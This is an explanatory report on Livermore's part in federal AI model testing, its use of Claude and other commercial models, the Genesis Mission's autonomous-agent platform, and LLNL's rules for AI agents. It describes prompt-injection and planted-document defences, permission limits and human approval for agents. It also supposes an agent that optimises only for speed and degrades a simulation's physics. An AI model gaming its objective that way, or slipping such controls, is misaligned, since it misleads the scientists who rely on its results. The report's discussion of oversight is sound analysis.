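On November 20, 2024, the AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which brings together experts from several agencies to develop tests, assess risks and red-team models. It covers nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists DOE and ten of its laboratories among the first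 members, including the three weapons laboratories (Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia). The Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health also joined.

This is the clearest public evidence that Livermore has a part in the government's testing of AI models. It shows that Livermore is a member of the task force, but not what its staff have tested or found. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL, 2024) named its two representatives on the task force, research psychologist Jessica Baweja and Nathan Hodas, who leads the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Livermore does not appear to have published a similar announcement.

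The public documents on the classifier, the agreement and the task force do not name any Livermore employee, report or project that evaluates AI models for nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber risks. The laboratory's published work on language models, such as TrustLLM, tested general trustworthiness instead. Los Alamos has been more open about its study with OpenAI of the biological risks of AI models. Livermore may well do comparable work in secret, since the agreement with Commerce is partly for classified evaluations, but task force membership alone does not show that it does.

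### Federal testing in late 2026

The testing arrangements continued under new names after the change of president in January 2025. In June 2025, the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By May 2026, the task force had participants from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. CAISI has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as Anthropic (2026) notes.

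Trump then created a separate process for models that are good at hacking, in an order dated June 2, 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told several agencies to develop classified tests of cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence and code-breaking, decides which models meet that threshold.

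Companies that choose to take part would give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that get early access to strengthen their defences. The order expressly rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence for new models.

The order does not mention DOE, NNSA or any national laboratory, although it allows the agencies in charge to coordinate with others. It is therefore not evidence that Livermore helps test models for hacking. It also does not replace DOE's leading role in testing models for nuclear risks under the 2024 agreement.

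The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline at the start of August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. Some details emerged after officials met large technology companies on August 4. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would exempt lower-cost open models. The White House had still not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News (2026).

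The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. If it published its test questions, developers could train models to pass them, and hostile states could learn which abilities worried it most. In June, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing reports on advanced models, according to *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026).

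But the rules of the process are less sensitive than the test questions. A coalition of groups from the left and right called for the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that the large companies had seen it, while the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The exemption for lower-cost models might address some of the open-source developers' concerns, but they cannot be sure they qualify without reading the rules. NNSA had shown with its list of nuclear indicators that an agency can write a version of its criteria for outsiders, although it gave that list to one company, not the public.

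In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no independent expert is in a position to catch mistakes. The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, who get the most capable models before anyone else. The federation proposed that NIST publish such criteria and that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors, with government agencies still making the final decision. It accepted that this would take extra time and money, but argued that the centres already have the necessary staff and secure buildings. Livermore is also a federally funded research centre, but the federation suggested four others: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses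 and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

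## Work with AI companies and the Genesis Mission

While NNSA was testing Claude for nuclear risks, Livermore was introducing it to staff for everyday work. The laboratory began with a pilot, and in March 2025 about 3,200 scientists and operational staff learned about Claude at the laboratory's aiEDGE for Innovation Day. That July, Livermore extended Claude for Enterprise, the version for large organisations, to its entire staff of about 10,000.

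Anthropic expected them to use it for research in fusion, 3D printing and biology, for writing supercomputer code and for routine documents. It also listed emergency response, where Claude would help analyse data from the National Atmospheric Release Advisory Center, a Livermore unit that helps officials respond to nuclear, chemical and biological releases. An error about where a radioactive cloud is heading could send people the wrong way, so mistakes in this work are more serious than mistakes in the first draft of a memo.

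The company listed single sign-on, audit logs, end-to-end encryption, and role-based access controls as security features. These limit who can use Claude and record what users do with it. They don't check whether its answers are right, so scientists have to do that themselves.

Anthropic suggested that Claude could help teams whose work might span classified and unclassified projects. But FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab* described a narrower plan to let staff use Claude with sensitive unclassified data. They could do this when Livermore eventually got a version approved at FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the government's security program for cloud services.

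The laboratory's general rules for commercial models make the same distinction. Staff who use these models through LivAI, a central service, may enter controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret, but not classified data or personal details. Each user can spend $500 a year before having to ask for more. For classified work, LLNL runs open-weight models such as Llama and Mistral on its own computers, so the data never go to an outside company. LLNL gives OpenAI as its example of a commercial supplier and does not mention Claude, so the exact terms for Claude could differ.

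### Whether Livermore still uses Claude

Claude was available across the laboratory when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology on February 27, 2026, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Agencies that already relied on it had six months to phase it out. A federal judge halted the order on March 26 while the case continued, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

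That July, DOE's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, said the department could keep working with Claude for now because DOE had bought it in 2024, and added that "everybody wants it." DOE's inventory of AI uses listed Livermore as one of three laboratories piloting Claude for coding, according to FedScoop's *Energy IT shop not interested in Grok, Perplexity*.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in its main case, striking down the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk under one law and a directive that barred military contractors from dealing with it. A second designation, under a law that covers federal purchasing more broadly, was still before an appeals court in September. Alder (2026) reported in *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* that the Commerce Secretary described the company and the government as "in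 tune together", and that a senior Pentagon official insisted a day later that the company was still a designated risk.

Livermore is overseen by DOE, not the Pentagon, and DOE seemed in no rush to stop using Claude. The laboratory therefore probably still uses it, at least for coding. But the most recent specific evidence is from July and concerns a pilot. Neither DOE nor Livermore appears to have said since then whether all 10,000 staff still have access.

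### The AI Jam and other developers

In early 2025, DOE held its first "1,000 Scientist AI Jam", where scientists from several national laboratories tried AI companies' models on problems from their own research. Anthropic supplied Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had released that week. The scientists were to try it on the stages of a project, from understanding the problem and searching the literature to planning experiments, writing code and analysing results.

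A scientist who has spent years on a problem can spot a plausible but useless answer that an ordinary benchmark might miss. But scientists' impressions are hard to compare when they work on different problems and have no common way of scoring the answers. Anthropic's announcement did not describe a scoring method, and neither the company nor DOE appears to have published results. The jam is therefore evidence that the laboratories examined the models, but not of how well the models performed.

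In the same announcement, Anthropic mentioned that DOE laboratories, which it did not name, had taken part in NNSA's red-teaming of Claude.

Livermore has also held jam sessions and continuing discussions with Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta, xAI and Google, according to Antoun's *Science and Technology on a Mission* (2026). The laboratory is helping to strengthen the open software for AMD's chips. Staff at the National Ignition Facility, the laboratory's giant fusion laser, worked with Amazon Web Services on an AI system for troubleshooting and maintenance, according to GovCIO Media's *DOE National Labs Launch New AI Tools for Operational Efficiency*.

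Antoun, who manages Livermore's energy and homeland security programme, also lists a "LANL / Nvidia system with classified Open AI models" among the industry partnerships (LANL is Los Alamos National Laboratory). The entry suggests that Livermore has some access to OpenAI's models for classified work, but it is a single line on a slide and doesn't specify who may use the system or for what. This arrangement would differ from LivAI, which doesn't allow classified data.

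Westlund (2026), in *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable*, lists OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, among the tools on Livermore's computing systems, where it runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that restricts what a program can reach. An intern who first tried Codex at the laboratory's July 2026 clinic on AI agents found it "pretty powerful". According to LLNL (2026), the organisers told participants that agents need more careful checking than a chatbot because they can read files, change code and run programs. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and AMD sent representatives to the clinic's industry panel.

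### What the Genesis Mission is building

Most of these companies also contribute to the Genesis Mission, which the White House compared to the Manhattan Project when it launched the programme in November 2025. The programme aims to speed up research by linking the laboratories' resources with AI.

DOE had proposed a similar program, Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST), 16 months earlier, in July 2024. FASST would have used all 17 laboratories to prepare scientific data for AI, build more efficient supercomputers and develop AI models for research. Genesis probably grew out of FASST, given the resemblance, though the earlier plan cannot prove it. In *A New Frontier to Solidify Domestic Leadership* (2024), DOE promised to study how large AI systems behave and to promote their safety, trustworthiness and privacy, whereas Genesis officials talk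 mainly about doubling the productivity of American research and staying ahead of rivals.

Two Livermore scientists hold leading posts in the Genesis Mission. Brian Spears is the technical director and Jeff Hittinger is the operations officer. Spears's deputy is Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory. Five teams handle infrastructure, data, models, partnerships and the "national challenges", the problems Genesis is supposed to solve. Bremer's *A National Security AI Platform* lists the leaders of these teams, none of whom comes from Livermore.

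The Genesis Mission's centrepiece is the American Science and Security Platform, which *The Genesis Mission* (Spears, 2026) describes as "agent-first". If a scientist asked it for an alloy that stays strong at a certain temperature, one agent would collect existing knowledge, another would propose candidates, and a third would set up simulations on a supercomputer. Other agents would then design an experiment, run it in an automated laboratory and analyse the measurements, which would guide the next round. The agents would use companies' general-purpose models for much of the reasoning, and DOE's specialised models and simulation codes for the science.

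Bremer, who directs Livermore's AI Innovation Incubator, gives a timetable in which the agents become more independent each year:

| Fiscal year | Main goals |
|---|---|
| 2026 | A first usable version of the platform, and a security review of its design |
| 2027 | Workflows that run for several days and steer themselves |
| 2028 | Agents that run whole facilities, and a platform that improves itself |

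Some of the goals were still rough. One of them, "expansion of scale", carried a note in brackets to define it better.

The government wanted a first working platform by August 2026, but it is unclear whether DOE met that deadline. When DOE updated *The Genesis Mission* (2025) on September 18, it still wrote that Genesis "is building" the platform. DOE had unveiled the platform by late November, according to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026), which doesn't give the exact date. DOE may have shown a basic version in August and kept building, or it may have been late.

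Funding is also uncertain. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to Genesis, and companies have promised $2.5 billion, largely in computing time and access to models. But both houses of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office. A draft Senate bill would allow about $468 million for Genesis work in three DOE offices. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that the lack of funding was limiting its impact.

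### Livermore's projects

LLNL leads 10 Genesis projects and contributes to 19 led by other institutions, together about a tenth of the first-year total of 297 given in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The 10 it leads are all in Phase I, the earlier of two stages, and cover supercomputing, fusion, Earth systems, materials, biology, quantum technology and fundamental physics. AI safety is not among the subjects, although a project on fusion could still include work on whether its model can be trusted.

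Livermore also worked on Aires Tide, an experimental flight-test vehicle that NNSA (2026) announced in June as a product of Genesis. The designers used AI, supercomputers and 3D printing to move from design to flight testing faster and at lower cost. Livermore used AI to optimise the payload and contributed simulations. Its partners were Sandia, Los Alamos and the Kansas City National Security Campus. Genesis therefore includes work in the nuclear weapons complex as well as basic science, and a faster design process leaves less time to notice an AI model's mistakes.

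### Rules for AI agents

In December 2025, the Department of Energy (DOE) adopted a policy on generative AI, *DOE P 203.1* (2025). The policy exempts most basic and applied research, but it covers research to develop particular applications for the department or the nation, with Genesis as the example. It also exempts generative AI that forms part of a national security system. Such systems have their own security rules, and outsiders cannot learn from this policy what a weapons programme requires of its AI.

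LLNL's own instructions limit an AI agent to the permissions it needs, and by default it can read data but not change them. A person has to approve any destructive action, such as deleting files. The agent's passwords or keys must expire quickly and work only for a limited purpose. A researcher who cannot restrict an agent's tools in this way must stop and consult the computing staff or a security officer.

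Other rules deal with the attacks that worried participants in the January 2024 workshop. To defend against prompt injection, LLNL recommends that when a model searches a collection of documents, the system's own instructions override anything written in them. It also recommends checking where the documents came from, in case somebody has planted false ones. Staff must treat a downloaded model like any other software, because some file formats can hide code that runs when the model loads. DOE bans models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

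In one Livermore project, agents working within such limits build programs for supercomputers, run them, find out why they fail and make them faster. They can also carry out a scaling study, which measures how much a program speeds up on more nodes, the separate computers that make up a supercomputer. LLNL gives a hypothetical example of a study from four to 64 nodes. A job that takes 64 minutes on four nodes would ideally take four minutes on 64, but it usually takes longer because the nodes have to exchange data.

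Tuning programs to run faster is a sensible task to try agents on, since an expert can repeat a run and compare the times. But an agent that optimized only for speed might choose a setting that made the program's physics less accurate. LLNL says people guide the agents and validate the results, and that experts stay involved in critical decisions. It does not specify in its public summary which decisions count as critical or how often the agents made errors.

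Human approval will be harder to keep up on the Genesis platform, where the 2027 goal is for workflows to steer themselves for days. Grisham (2026), in *DOE Data Days 2026*, promises that the platform "keeps humans in control while removing workflow bottlenecks", but requiring a person to approve each step creates a bottleneck. People could approve only the riskiest steps, such as starting an experiment, but somebody would have to decide in advance which steps those are.

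Grisham, a Sandia employee who helps lead the Genesis data team, acknowledges that several problems remain unsolved, including security standards, methods for assessing risk, and whether an agent should have the same access to data as a person. Another is the "mosaic effect", in which pieces of information that are harmless separately reveal a secret when combined. An agent searching many databases could accidentally reveal a secret this way, even if it had permission to read every one of them.

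### Objections from Tri-Valley CAREs

Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group that monitors the laboratory, worries that AI will speed up nuclear weapons work while public oversight stays as slow as before. Because weapons activities make up roughly 89% of Livermore's requested budget for fiscal 2027, the group concludes that most of the laboratory's AI work must also relate to weapons. But AI spending need not be divided in the same way as the whole budget. The group argues more convincingly that basic science projects can strengthen staff, facilities and computers that the weapons programme also uses. Much of Livermore's fusion research, for example, takes place at the National Ignition Facility, which also serves the weapons programme.

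The group's most specific concern is worker safety. DOE has described using AI to help with safety paperwork and production planning. If a model summarised a requirement wrongly or relied on an out-of-date record, workers handling explosives or radioactive material might get the wrong protective equipment. The group also fears that software designed to shorten the time between experiments would overlook maintenance, training or another job in the same room. In an emergency, AI could underestimate a release or make it hard for responders to explain their decisions.

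Tri-Valley CAREs also wants to know how much money each of Livermore's 10 projects will receive, which companies will take part, and whether the work will need more electricity or water. It asks for clear standards on when staff may use AI, independent checks of the results, records of uncertainty, and someone to hold accountable when a recommendation is wrong.

Kim Budil, the laboratory's director, says Livermore is pursuing the benefits of AI "while ensuring these tools are deployed responsibly, securely and for meaningful mission impact". LLNL also stresses validation. The group acknowledges that both DOE and the laboratory have accepted the need for human oversight, so the disagreement is over how specific those commitments should be. LLNL's rules for agents partly address this by specifying when a person must step in. But they govern what software may do on a computer, and would not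 help a safety officer decide whether to rely on an AI summary of a building's hazards. Secrecy can explain withholding details of weapons work, but it is a weaker reason for not publishing the water and electricity needs of a project on Earth systems.

### Relying on the companies' models

Livermore belongs to a government task force that tests AI models, and it also uses models from the companies whose products the government tests. The published arguments about this arrangement concern dependence and openness. Nobody appears to have argued publicly that it has made the laboratory more lenient in judging any model.

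According to Bremer, the laboratories need the companies' reasoning models to speed up science, and the companies need the laboratories' experiments to make up for a shortage of scientific data. Companies supply computing credits, hardware and engineers as well as models, and they help design the platform. Anthropic said it would use what it learned at the AI Jam to improve Claude, so the scientists who try out a model are also helping its maker develop it.

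After the dispute with Anthropic showed how suddenly an agency could lose its main AI supplier, DOE decided to offer its employees a wider choice of models, according to FedScoop. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress ask how difficult and costly it is for agencies to switch suppliers. Livermore has some protection because it runs open-weight models itself, and no company can withdraw those.

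Tri-Valley CAREs warns that weapons work may come to depend on proprietary software and contractors' systems that the public cannot examine through the usual environmental and safety reviews. Adding a second supplier would not solve this, because its model could be just as closed.
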